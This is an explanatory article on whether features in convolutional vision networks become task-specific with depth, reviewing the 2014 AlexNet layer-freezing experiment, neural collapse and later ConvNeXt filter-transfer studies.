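# How features in vision networks change from general to specific with depth

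## What "general" and "specific" mean for a layer

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that recognises what an image shows. It passes the pixels through a stack of layers and outputs a score for each class it can recognise, such as "leopard" or "street sign". The network learns what each layer should compute from labelled examples. A common view is that the early layers compute general things, like edges and patches of colour, that are useful for almost any visual task, while the late layers compute things specific to the task the network was trained on. This matters in practice because engineers often take a network trained on one collection of images and reuse its early layers on another, and they have to decide how many layers to keep.

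According to the Stanford course slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), convolutional networks dominated computer vision from roughly 2012 to 2020, after which another design, the transformer, took over. Much of the evidence on general and specific layers comes from that period.

### From pixels to features

In the slides' example, the input is a 32×32 colour image with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small array of weights, here 5×5×3. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the 75 products and a constant. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a 28×28 grid of sums, called the filter's activation map. Six filters produce six maps, and each map is one channel of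 the layer's output. A simple function then sets the negative values to zero.

The second layer does the same thing to the output of the first. Its input has six channels, so its filters measure 5×5×6, and ten of them produce ten maps of 24×24. Each filter reads all six channels because, as Quinton and Chin explain in *Convolutional neural networks*, each channel past the first layer is a map of a simpler feature, and detecting a combination of features requires reading several maps at once. A corner detector, for instance, needs both the vertical and the horizontal edges. Deeper units also cover more of the image. One number in the second layer of this example depends on a 9×9 patch of pixels, and Li and colleagues show structures the size of eyes and letters by the sixth layer of a large network.

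Filters and features need separate names because layers are stacked. A feature is what a unit or channel computes from the image. In the first layer, the filter's weights determine the feature almost completely, and people can see what the weights detect by displaying them as a small picture. From the second layer on, the same weights compute a different feature if the channels below them change. A representation is the matrix of one layer's activations for a set of images, with one row per image and one column per unit.

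*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, the test case for much of the later work. The network has eight layers with weights. The first five are convolutional, and the last three are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The first layer has 96 filters of size 11×11×3. The last has 1,000 units, one for each class in the competition version of ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs.

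Training starts from small random weights. The network processes a batch of images, and a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the correct labels. Every weight in every layer then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the update as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. AlexNet went through its training images about 90 times. The loss compares the labels only with the network's final scores, so a filter in layer 3 comes to detect whatever helped to lower the loss in combination with all the other layers, which were changing at the same time. What it detects also depends on the random starting weights, so two networks with the same design, images and labels can end up different, which is called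 run-to-run divergence.

### Edges at one end, classes at the other

Krizhevsky and colleagues found striped patterns at various orientations and spacings, along with blobs of colour, in AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, which are waves that fade out away from the centre of a small window and respond to an edge or grating at a particular angle. The network ran on two graphics processors with limited connections between them. In every run, whatever the starting weights, one processor's filters became largely colourless and the other's largely coloured.

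Two years later, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs appeared in the first layer with different image collections and quite different training objectives, including some that use no labels. They were so common that people suspected bad settings or a software bug when a first layer lacked them. In the last layer of a classifier, each output unit stands for one class, and a unit for "tabby cat" has no obvious use in a task without cats. Features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere between the first layer and the last.

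The regularity has exceptions. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained AlexNet without labels on ordinary colour images, and most of the first-layer filters captured only colour. Edge detectors appeared when the images were first passed through a Sobel filter, which itself brings out edges. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports unusually smooth filters across the first layer of a ResNet-34 when part of the training signal came from event-camera data, which record changes in brightness. So the first layer does depend on the input and the training signal. But *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (2020) cites work from 1986 in which oriented filters emerged from images of pure noise, which contain no objects to recognise. This is a reason to be careful about inferring that a filter is common because it is useful.

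### Three claims under one word

People who call a layer "general" may mean any of three things:

1. Reuse: the layer's features, learned on task A, are useful for task B.
2. Agreement across tasks: networks trained on A and on B have similar features at that layer.
3. Agreement across runs: networks trained on the same task from different random starts have similar features at that layer.

A layer is general to the extent that the features it learned on one task, A, can be used for another task, B. If those features fail on B, the layer is specific to A. Yosinski and colleagues use the same definition, which makes generality relative to a pair of tasks.

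The usual way to reuse features is to copy the first few layers of a network trained on A, add randomly initialized layers on top, and train on B. The copied layers can be frozen, so their weights stay fixed, or fine-tuned, so their weights change along with the rest. The choice often depends on the amount of data, since fine-tuning many weights on a few images can cause overfitting. Good accuracy with frozen layers shows that their features work for B unchanged, whereas fine-tuning may change the layers so much that good accuracy shows only that the old weights were a decent starting point.

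A layer that hardly changes during fine-tuning is not necessarily general. *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations* (2022) reports that early layers change less than late ones even when a network trains from random weights, where there are no general features to preserve. Small changes in early layers are therefore weak evidence of generality unless they are compared with the changes in a network trained from random weights.

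### Different features, equally useful

Headlights, wheels or windows alone are usually enough to identify a car. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) models this with two classes that have two features each. In each class, 80% of the images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. A network quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly. Images it already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to further weight changes, so it memorises the remaining 10% individually instead of learning the other feature. Its final accuracy is 100% on the training images and 90% on new ones. The random initial weights determine which feature it learns, with even odds, so two runs have a 50% chance of relying on different features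 for cars while reaching the same accuracy.

Real networks trained separately show signs of learning different features. Heat maps for ten ResNet-34 networks highlight different parts of the same car photographs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, ten such networks averaged 71.66% accuracy with a spread of under half a point. Pooling their outputs raised accuracy to 76.85%, which Allen-Zhu and Li take as a sign that their features differed.

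Now suppose task B is to sort vehicles from animals in photographs that show wheels and headlights equally often. A wheel detector and a headlight detector would do equally well. Reuse is high here even though agreement across runs is low. The accuracies above are for the original task, so this last step is hypothetical, but it is plausible.

### Close agreement, little use

Two accurate classifiers with the same labels must give nearly the same scores to most images, because training pushed both towards the same answers. Their last layers therefore agree, even if their earlier layers differ.

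The agreement can reach the layer beneath the output too. Papyan, Han and Donoho, in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), found that when training continues long after the network has fitted its training images, the last hidden layer's activations for all images of a class converge on their mean. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), the means vᵢ of K classes, measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1, satisfy vᵢ·vⱼ = −1/(K−1) for every pair of different classes, so they are all equally far apart. With two classes the means are exact opposites, and with ten each pair has a dot product of −1/9.

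That formula doesn't include the random starting weights. In the limit of complete collapse, only the labels determine which training images lie close together. Any two collapsed networks with the same labels would then have the same representations of those images, up to a rotation and a change of scale.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, show how poorly such a layer can serve another task. In their example, a network is trained to tell animals from objects, using images of five kinds of each. If the layer maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points, no classifier that reads this layer can exceed 20% accuracy at telling the ten kinds apart, because it can only guess among the five kinds that share a point.

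Actual networks do not go this far. Hui and colleagues found collapse on training images in many settings but not on test images, so the 20% ceiling applies only to an idealised case. They did find an effect in the same direction in a milder experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle, saved it at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved version to tell all eight kinds apart. The more collapsed the version, the lower its final accuracy.

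Collapse does not always make a layer less useful for new tasks, though. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) tested a network on new classes with five labelled examples each. The top hidden layer worked better than the layer below, even though the top layer was more collapsed. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), theory predicts small transfer errors when the original task has enough classes and enough images per class. The difference is probably that a network trained on two classes discards distinctions that a network trained on many classes has to keep. Agreement between runs does not show whether a collapsed layer will transfer well.

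A network's first layer can respond to image patterns in much the same way whether its training labels are real or random. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) measured a first layer's energy profile, which is how strongly its filters, taken together, respond to each pattern of variation in small image patches, from coarse to fine. Profiles from different random starts of VGG11, an 11-layer network, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, and profiles from VGG11 and a ResNet-18 correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. They then trained VGG11 on randomly assigned labels, which have no relation to the images and can only be memorised. The resulting profiles still correlated with those from the true labels at 0.90 to 0.96.

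For a simplified network without nonlinear steps, they derived the profile after t training steps. Apart from a small term left over from the random start, it is

eᵢ = c · λᵢ · |1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ| / (η²λᵢ²)

where eᵢ is the response to pattern i, λᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the training patches, η is the step size and c is a constant. Early in training eᵢ grows in proportion to λᵢ, which favours coarse patterns. After very long training it approaches a multiple of 1/λᵢ, which evens out the differences in strength. Labels do not enter at all. The derivation assumes that labels are uncorrelated with individual patch patterns, and the correlations were indeed close to zero on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images, and on part of ImageNet.

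First layers may agree because images have similar statistics and gradient descent handles those statistics similarly. Chowers and Weiss also froze random filters in the first layer of VGG networks and trained the other layers on CIFAR-10. The deeper VGG networks did about as well as they did with learned filters. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiments, random first-layer filters reduced the accuracy of an AlexNet-type network on ImageNet, so how well random filters can replace learned ones depends on the network and the data. Showing that first-layer features can be reused takes separate evidence from showing that first layers are similar.

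### What falling agreement can show

Several comparisons of separately trained networks find less agreement in later layers. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) looked at changes to an image that leave a layer's activations the same. Two networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 from different starts shared fewer of these changes in their later layers than in their early ones. Both networks had the same task, so the difference between them cannot come from their late layers becoming specific to the task. The car example shows that this difference could arise even if the later layers were just as reusable.

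To measure how the task affects a layer's features, one has to compare networks trained on different tasks and account for differences caused by their random starts. Suppose a layer scores 0.6 for similarity between a network trained on A and one trained on B. If two networks trained on A from different random starts also score 0.6, changing the task has had no visible additional effect. If they score 0.9, changing the task probably has had an effect. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) examines different random starts and different datasets separately, and reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have similar early layers but not similar later ones. Even a clear effect of the task would show only that the features differ, and one would still have to test A's features on B to find out whether they work there.

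The main kinds of evidence bear on the three claims as follows.

| Evidence | What the experimenter does | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing and transferring layers | Copies layers from a network trained on A, holds them fixed and trains the rest on B | Reuse |
| Reading out or retraining single layers | Trains a linear classifier for B on one layer's activations, or lets only chosen layers change | Reuse |
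| Similarity scores | Compares two networks' representations of the same images | Agreement across tasks or across runs, depending on how the two networks differ |
| Stitching | Joins the front of one network to the back of another through a small trained layer | Agreement across runs when both networks share a task, judged by whether the back can use the front's features |

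## The 2014 layer-freezing experiment

By 2014, researchers already knew that the late layers of an ImageNet network could be useful for other tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) froze an AlexNet-type network and fed the activations of its late layers to simple linear classifiers. On Caltech-101, a collection of about 9,000 object pictures, a classifier using the sixth layer reached 86.9% accuracy with 30 training images per class. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, had reached 84.3%. The frozen features also did slightly better than hand-designed ones at recognising scenes such as diners and mosques (40.9% against 38.0%), even though the network had learned to recognise objects. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept the first seven layers of a similar network fixed and trained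 only a new output layer. Their network scored 86.5% on Caltech-101, while the same design trained from scratch on that dataset scored 46.5%.

A large network cannot learn good features of its own from the about 3,000 pictures used in these tests, so frozen, borrowed features can easily perform better even if they are partly specialised. To measure how much a network loses by borrowing features, the target task must have enough images for the network to learn good features itself. Yosinski and colleagues set up such a comparison, and their paper is the main source of the claim that features become specific with depth.

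### The design, with three layers copied

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, with about 645,000 images each. Task A was to recognise the classes in one group, and task B the classes in the other. They trained an eight-layer network, close to AlexNet, on each task and called the results baseA and baseB. They trained each network for 450,000 steps of 256 images, or about 180 passes through its half of the data. They used four random splits, which gave eight base networks.

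They then chose how many layers to copy (n), from 1 to 7, and built four more kinds of network. The steps for n = 3, with B as the target task, are as follows.

1. Copy layers 1 to 3 of baseB into a new network and give layers 4 to 8 random weights.
2. Freeze the copied layers and train layers 4 to 8 on B. The result is B3B, a selffer network.
3. Go back to the starting point in step 1 and train all eight layers on B. The result is B3B+.
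4. Copy layers 1 to 3 from baseA instead, freeze them, and train layers 4 to 8 on B. The result is A3B, a transfer network.
5. Start as in step 4, but train all eight layers on B. The result is A3B+.

The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of new images for which the network's highest-scoring class is correct. All five networks, counting baseB, have the same design and learn the same 500 classes, so their scores are comparable. Copying all eight layers would be pointless, because B8B would just be baseB and A8B would have no training on B.

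If A3B does as well as baseB, the third-layer features from A are as good for B as B's own. If A3B does worse, it is tempting to blame the features. But A3B differs from baseB in two respects. Its first three layers come from another task, and its upper layers had to learn on top of layers that could not adjust to them. B3B shares the second difference but not the first, so it serves as a control. For any n, the total loss splits into two parts:

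acc(baseB) − acc(AnB) = [acc(baseB) − acc(BnB)] + [acc(BnB) − acc(AnB)]

The first bracket is the accuracy lost by cutting the network and retraining its top layers. The second is the further accuracy lost by using features from A. With made-up scores of 62% for baseB, 59% for BnB and 57% for AnB, three of the five lost points would come from cutting and retraining, and two from A's features being less suitable for B.

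### Two causes of the loss

The base networks averaged 62.5% accuracy. The two kinds of frozen network compared with them like this:

| Layers copied and frozen | Selffer network BnB | Transfer network AnB | Main cause of the transfer network's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Same as base | Almost the same as base | Hardly any loss |
| 3 | Below base | Slightly below base | The cut |
| 4 or 5 | Furthest below base | Clearly below base | The cut |
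| 6 or 7 | Nearly back to base | Clearly below base, by about 8 points at layer 7 | Features specific to A |

The selffer networks gave a surprising result. When Yosinski and colleagues froze the first four layers of baseB and retrained the other four on the same task, accuracy fell. The frozen features were suitable for B, because baseB had used them to reach the full base accuracy. Its original weights for layers 5 to 8 worked well with those features, but retraining did not produce weights that were as good.

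Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. When a network's layers train together, units in neighbouring layers come to depend on one another in complicated ways, and the upper layers cannot relearn these dependencies alone. The fine-tuned selffer networks, BnB+, support this explanation. They started with the same copied weights, but all their layers could change, and they performed about as well as the base networks.

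The loss was greatest in the middle of the network. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that cuts near the output do little harm because the one or two remaining layers are easy to relearn. After a cut near the input, above layer 1 or 2, nearly the whole network trains together again.

Dropout may also have contributed. It sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, and its inventors meant it to stop units from relying too closely on one another. The networks used dropout in fully connected layers 6 and 7, where the cut reduced accuracy only slightly, but not in the convolutional layers, where it reduced accuracy most. Because depth and dropout varied together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

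Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, propose a more detailed mechanism. Each training step adjusts the upper part of the network to separate the current features, however tangled they are. It also adjusts the lower part to produce features that suit the current upper part, however complicated its boundaries between classes. The resulting features can be needlessly complex but work well with one particular classifier, and a new classifier trained on them is unlikely to arrive at the same solution.

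To prevent this, Sato and colleagues trained the lower part against a long series of weak classifiers, each fitted to a small batch of images and then discarded, so the features could not become tailored to any one of them. A new classifier then performed well on the frozen features even when trained on only one image per class. This result makes their mechanism plausible and suggests that co-adaptation depends on how a network is trained. It does not explain why the middle layers of AlexNet are affected most.

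Features without co-adaptation are not necessarily more general. Sato and colleagues' features gathered almost at a single point for each class, much as in neural collapse. This clustering can make a layer less useful for a new task.

### How specific is the last hidden layer?

When Yosinski and colleagues copied seven layers from A, only the output layer was new. A7B is therefore a linear classifier for B that takes as input the last hidden layer of a network trained on A. Its accuracy was roughly 54.5%, about 8 percentage points below the base score, or 87% of it. Random guessing among 500 classes would give 0.2%.

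The layer most specific to A still gave most of the accuracy on 500 classes that the original network had never had to recognise. "Specific" here means measurably worse than features learned for B, but still quite useful. This fits with the good results that Donahue and colleagues and Zeiler and Fergus had obtained from late layers. On a small dataset, the benefit of learning from a million images can easily outweigh a loss of this size.

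The measurement is also cleaner at layer 7 than in the middle of the network. Splitting the loss in two assumes that retraining the upper layers is about as hard on A's features as on B's. A matching set of upper layers is known to exist for B's features, but may not exist for A's. Good upper layers for A's features may therefore be harder to find, as well as less accurate once found. If so, part of the apparent specificity at layers 4 and 5 could be a training difficulty. This is a much smaller worry at layer 7, where only the output layer is retrained, because gradient descent can easily fit a linear classifier to fixed features.

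### Man-made and natural objects

Classifying one random half of ImageNet's classes is very similar to classifying the other half. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, from tabby cat to cheetah, and a random split puts six or seven of them in each half on average. A network trained on half A will learn features for telling cats apart that will also help with the cats in half B.

Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second pair of tasks that were as different in meaning as possible within ImageNet, which takes its classes from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of concepts. They put the 522 classes under "artifact" into a man-made group and the 410 under "organism" into a natural group, then assigned the other 68 by hand. Pizza and bagels went into the man-made group, and strawberries and volcanoes into the natural one. This gave 551 man-made and 449 natural classes. A reviewer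 objected that the split was a manual decision. Yosinski and colleagues replied that these were the only two large groups in the hierarchy that did not overlap, so they had influenced only the placement of the other 68 classes.

With seven frozen layers, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random halves. The loss also grew faster as more layers were copied. Both cases used the same network design and method, so the difference of 17 points comes from the choice of tasks. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) reports a similar result from tests on 17 visual recognition tasks, where performance under different choices, including which layer to use, correlated with a task's distance from the original one.

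Yosinski and colleagues plotted base and transfer networks for the man-made and natural groups but no selffer networks, so it is unknown how much of the loss in the middle layers came from the cut. At layer 7, most of the 25-point loss is probably due to specificity, since the cut caused very little loss there in the random halves.

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, found another sign that random halves are an easy case. They compared an AlexNet trained on half of the classes with one trained on all 1,000, whose last layer they then retrained for that half. When the halves were random, the additional classes helped. Huh and colleagues point out that a random split almost always puts very similar classes on both sides, so the result may only mean that learning to recognize poodles helps a network recognize huskies.

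The researchers then split the classes so that those in different halves had no close common ancestor in WordNet, which put mostly inanimate objects in one half and living things in the other. With this split, the networks trained on a single half did better than the full network. Features learned for unrelated classes did not help at the top of the network, and learning both sets together seems to have made the late features slightly worse for each.

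### Where the transition lies

Yosinski and colleagues asked whether features change from general to specific at a single layer or over several, and whether this happens near the start, middle or end of the network. For two random halves of ImageNet, the change is gradual and spans several layers. Layers 1 and 2 are general. From layer 3 on, the features become less and less suitable for the other task, but this is the main reason for the drop in accuracy after transfer only at layers 6 and 7.

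Accuracy drops more between the man-made and natural groups, and the loss grows faster with depth. So the depth up to which an AlexNet's features are general depends on the pair of tasks. An engineer who froze five layers because that worked for one pair could lose much more accuracy on another.

The usual argument for general features is based on the edge and colour detectors in the first layer. The experiment gave direct evidence that second-layer features can also be reused, at least between similar tasks.

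### Frozen random layers

A layer might transfer well because its exact features hardly matter. Jarrett and colleagues (2009) had found that random filters worked almost as well as learned ones on Caltech-101 in networks with two or three learned layers. Yosinski and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the first n layers at their random starting weights and training the rest.

Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Features from a distant task did much better at every depth. The upper layers' ability to adapt to any input therefore cannot explain why layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly.

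The near-chance results, however, may be due more to the difficulty of training five layers on top of three random ones than to the random features themselves. With three random layers the training loss never converged, and Yosinski and colleagues note that different settings might have worked much better. Donahue and colleagues also tried random weights in their network and found that the resulting features performed about as well as traditional hand-designed ones. Since they trained only a linear classifier on top, their result suggests that random layers preserve a fair amount of useful information.

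Yosinski and colleagues suggest overfitting as another reason for their disagreement with Jarrett and colleagues. A network trained on a small dataset may overfit, which would lower the score of the learned filters and make random ones look good by comparison. To check for overfitting in their own networks, they trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with different limits on the number of images per class. Raising the limit from 500 to 1,000 images increased accuracy from 47.6% to 54.1%, but raising it to 1,300, which includes the whole dataset, added only 1.1 points. They took this as a sign that networks trained on the full dataset overfitted only slightly. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of networks also differed in depth, layer sizes and the function applied after each filter.

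### The gain from fine-tuning

When the layers copied from A could change during training on B, the networks outperformed the base networks trained on B alone by an average of 1.6 percentage points across all seven values of n, and by 2.1 points when at least five layers came from A. The benefit was surprising because engineers had mostly used transfer to make up for a lack of data, and the target task had 645,000 images. It was also surprising that the benefit lasted through 450,000 further training steps.

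Having learned from A helped the AnB+ networks, and their longer training does not explain the gain. They train for twice as long in total as base networks, but so do BnB+ networks, which the AnB+ networks still beat by 1.4 points on average, or by 1.7 with at least five copied layers.

That doesn't necessarily mean that A's features survived and were reused. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, show that earlier training can help even when the two tasks seem to have no features in common. They trained a small convolutional network on images of random coloured pixels with random labels, then measured how quickly it could memorise random labels for real photographs from CIFAR-10. For a range of training lengths, training on random pixels reduced the time still needed to memorise the photographs' labels by more than training on the photographs for the same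 amount of time.

Part of the effect came from the last layer's weights, which had grown more than tenfold, because larger weights can speed up later training. In a similar case, where a network had first memorised other random labels, scaling the last layer's weights back to their original size removed that layer's contribution entirely. The convolutional layers still helped after the same treatment, so their contribution came from the structure of their weights, not the size.

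Weight size is unlikely to explain the gain in the 2014 experiment. The last layer always started from random weights, and the BnB+ networks inherited weights that had been trained for just as long but showed no comparable gain. Yu and Guth also measured the speed of memorisation, whereas Yosinski and colleagues measured accuracy on new images. Yu and Guth's result is still a good reason to judge A's features by the frozen networks rather than the fine-tuned ones.

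The gain also grew slightly with the number of copied layers, while the frozen networks got worse. An engineer with plenty of data might therefore do best to copy nearly all the layers and fine-tune them, even though the last ones are the most specific.

### Limits of the evidence

The AnB curve on its own overstates how specific the features are, because most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 also appeared when the task stayed the same. Anyone who repeats the experiment without its control, the selffer networks, will count this training difficulty as evidence of specialised features. People often remember the result without that control. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, describe how the growing loss with depth led to a widely accepted conclusion that deep filters are specialised.

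Each point came from only a few runs. Training one network took about 9.5 days on a graphics processor of the time, so running all four treatments at seven depths in both directions for a single split, plus the two base networks, would take 58 networks and about 550 days of processor time. To compensate, Yosinski and colleagues averaged the fine-tuning gain over several depths, and argued that similar results at layers 5, 6 and 7 made large random variation unlikely. The drops of 8 and 25 points are large enough that a few more runs would probably not overturn them. Finer distinctions, such as whether a cut at layer 4 or layer 5 does more harm, are less certain.

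Changing from A to B also changed both the labels and the photographs. A late layer might be specific to A because it kept only what A's labels require, or because it was never trained on the kinds of objects in B. Huh and colleagues came closer to separating these explanations by training an AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with just 127 coarse labels, such as "monkey". They then tested whether its late activations placed images of the same finer class, such as macaques, near one another. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels. A late layer can thus keep many distinctions that its labels did not require, which suggests that unfamiliar objects may account for a good part of the accuracy lost in transfer between man-made and natural classes. This evidence is indirect because the test used nearest neighbours and did not retrain any layers.

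Even the man-made and natural tasks are similar, because both consist of naming the main object in a photograph from the same dataset. The experiment did not include judging distance, outlining objects or reading medical scans, for which the useful features could diverge earlier or later in the network. Huh and colleagues similarly suspect that the standard target tasks in transfer research are too much like ImageNet to test generality properly. Yosinski and colleagues also did not vary the design of the network, and later repeats on newer designs have had different results.

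## The freezing experiment repeated on newer networks

A decade after the AlexNet experiment, Babaiee and colleagues repeated its man-made/natural version on newer networks and rejected the usual conclusion that features become more specific with depth. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, accuracy on the natural classes did not fall, no matter how many layers used filters from a network trained on the man-made classes. Their explanation, the master key filters hypothesis, is that some sets of filters suit visual data in general, and that networks like ConvNeXt tend towards them at every depth, whatever the dataset, task or architecture.

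The result looks solid, but it concerns only one part of each layer. Which part depends on how ConvNeXt computes a convolution.

### A convolution in two steps

In an ordinary convolutional layer, like those of AlexNet, each output channel reads all the input channels. If Xⱼ is input channel j, Yᵢ is output channel i and ∗ means sliding a filter over a map, the layer computes

Yᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

with a separate small array of weights Kᵢⱼ for every pair of channels. ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, splits this work. A depthwise convolution first applies one filter to each channel:

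Yⱼ = Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ

A pointwise convolution then mixes the channels at each position in the image:

Zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · Yⱼ

Here Kⱼ is a spatial pattern, such as a 7×7 blur, and Wᵢⱼ is a single number. The depthwise step filters each channel separately, and the pointwise step combines channels one pixel at a time.

Most of the weights are in the pointwise step. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) gives the number of weights for C channels and k×k filters as k²C² in an ordinary layer and k²C + C² in a split one. The last stage of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 768 channels and 7×7 filters, so by this formula it would have 37,632 depthwise weights and 589,824 pointwise ones, and the spatial filters would be about 6% of the total. Their real share is smaller because each block has two pointwise steps, with more channels between them.

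### Copying only the spatial filters

Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made classes and copied the depthwise filters of its first n layers into a new network. They froze those filters and trained all the other weights, including the pointwise weights in those n layers, on the natural classes. When they copied the depthwise filters of all layers, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network trained only on the natural classes.

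They then shuffled the copied filters at random across layers, and accuracy was 86.2%. When they kept only the filters of the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network, accuracy was again 86.9%. Those three layers have 96 filters each, so the network used 288 distinct spatial patterns instead of several thousand.

For a wider range of tasks they used ConvNeXt Femto, a smaller version, and six datasets besides ImageNet. They froze the depthwise filters from one dataset in every layer and trained the other weights on another dataset for 300 epochs, or passes through the data. The control was a selffer network with the target dataset's own filters, since copied filters have the advantage of an earlier round of training. Some of the results were as follows, with changes in percentage points relative to the selffer network:

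| Target dataset (training images) | Trained from scratch | Own filters, frozen | ImageNet filters | Food filters | Flowers filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food (75,000) | 87.6% | 87.3% | +0.3 | – | −8.2 |
| Sketches (50,000) | 66.6% | 66.6% | +0.5 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 96.9% | 97.1% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| STL-10 (5,000) | 80.4% | 82.7% | +0.5 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Cat and dog breeds (3,680) | 36.3% | 52.4% | +3.6 | +9.5 | −7.2 |
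| Flowers (2,040) | 66.0% | 69.1% | +4.1 | +2.5 | – |

Filters from larger datasets generally did better, and the subject of the images hardly mattered. Babaiee and colleagues conclude that more varied training makes filters more universal. They add that no two datasets harmed each other, although mutual harm would be expected if each had specialised filters. The full results agree except in two pairs, where the smaller loss was 0.1 points each time.

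Size doesn't fully explain the results, however. On the breeds dataset, filters from hand-drawn sketches added 11.5 points. Filters from food, STL-10 and CIFAR-10 also beat those from ImageNet, even though ImageNet is far larger and has many photographs of cats and dogs.

The large gains at the bottom of the table are weak evidence about specialisation. A network that scores 36.3% when trained from scratch has probably learned poor filters, and almost any well-trained replacement will help. The food, sketch and CIFAR-10 rows are more informative, because those datasets are large enough for a network to learn good filters. Replacing those filters with ImageNet filters does not reduce accuracy, which is strong evidence that depthwise filters are general.

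The same caution applies to the experiment closest to the 2014 curve. Babaiee and colleagues copied depthwise filters from a food network into a network for cat and dog breeds, one more layer at a time. Accuracy rose until about the eighth layer and then levelled off, whereas AlexNet's had fallen. With all layers copied, the food filters gave about 62% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for filters learned from the breeds dataset itself. The late food filters were clearly useful for recognising pets. But the breeds dataset had only 3,680 photographs to learn from, so the comparison cannot show whether the food filters were as good as filters learned from plenty of pet photographs.

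### A filter is not a feature

In a deep layer, the filter determines only a small part of the feature. Putting the two steps together, a ConvNeXt channel computes

Zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · (Kⱼ ∗ Xⱼ)

before normalisation and the nonlinear step. Babaiee and colleagues copied Kⱼ. The new network learned its own Wᵢⱼ, and its input Xⱼ was also new, because it came from layers whose channel mixing had changed. Suppose Kⱼ is a blur. If channel j marks wheels in the man-made network, the filter produces a blurred map of wheels. If channel j marks ears in the natural network, the same filter produces a blurred map of ears.

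Shuffling can move a filter from layer 12 to an unrelated channel in layer 4, where it cannot compute what it computed before. Accuracy still fell by only 0.7 points, so the network depended on having suitable spatial patterns rather than on the man-made network's features.

Transfers between designs support the same interpretation. HorNet also uses depthwise convolutions, but its layers differ in size from ConvNeXt's, so Babaiee and colleagues listed all its filters in order and copied them into ConvNeXt Femto from the start of the list. Many of them therefore ended up at a different depth. On the breeds dataset, filters from ImageNet-trained HorNets gave 58.8% to 63.3%, compared with 56.0% for filters from an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt Femto. Filters from a HorNet trained on food gave 55.5%, still above the 52.4% for filters trained on the breeds dataset itself.

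The ConvNeXt results therefore do not contradict those of Yosinski and colleagues, who froze whole layers and so froze the complete features. Spatial patterns can be general at every depth even if the features built from them become specific. The specificity would then come from the channel mixing, which ConvNeXt relearned for each new task.

Babaiee and colleagues tested this possibility by freezing the pointwise layers and training the rest. In the selffer networks, accuracy dropped from 87.6% to 63.6% on food, even though the frozen layers came from a network trained on food, and from 66.6% to 47.7% on sketches. The selffer network beat training from scratch only on the breeds dataset. The selffer networks learned unusually noisy depthwise filters, a sign that training had not converged properly. Babaiee and colleagues suggest fragile co-adaptation as the cause and conclude that the drop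 does not prove the pointwise layers specialised.

In a rough comparison with the selffer network for the same target, pointwise layers from a different dataset appear to have lost a further 0.1 to 11.8 points in all 36 combinations, whereas depthwise filters from other datasets had often brought a gain. This would be expected if channel mixing were partly specific. However, the largest loss came from using ImageNet's pointwise layers on cat and dog breeds, although other pairs of datasets are less alike. Problems in training probably distort these numbers too much to settle the matter.

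### Eight filters for every layer

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, reduced the set of spatial patterns to eight. This strengthens the case for general filters, and so for looking elsewhere for specificity.

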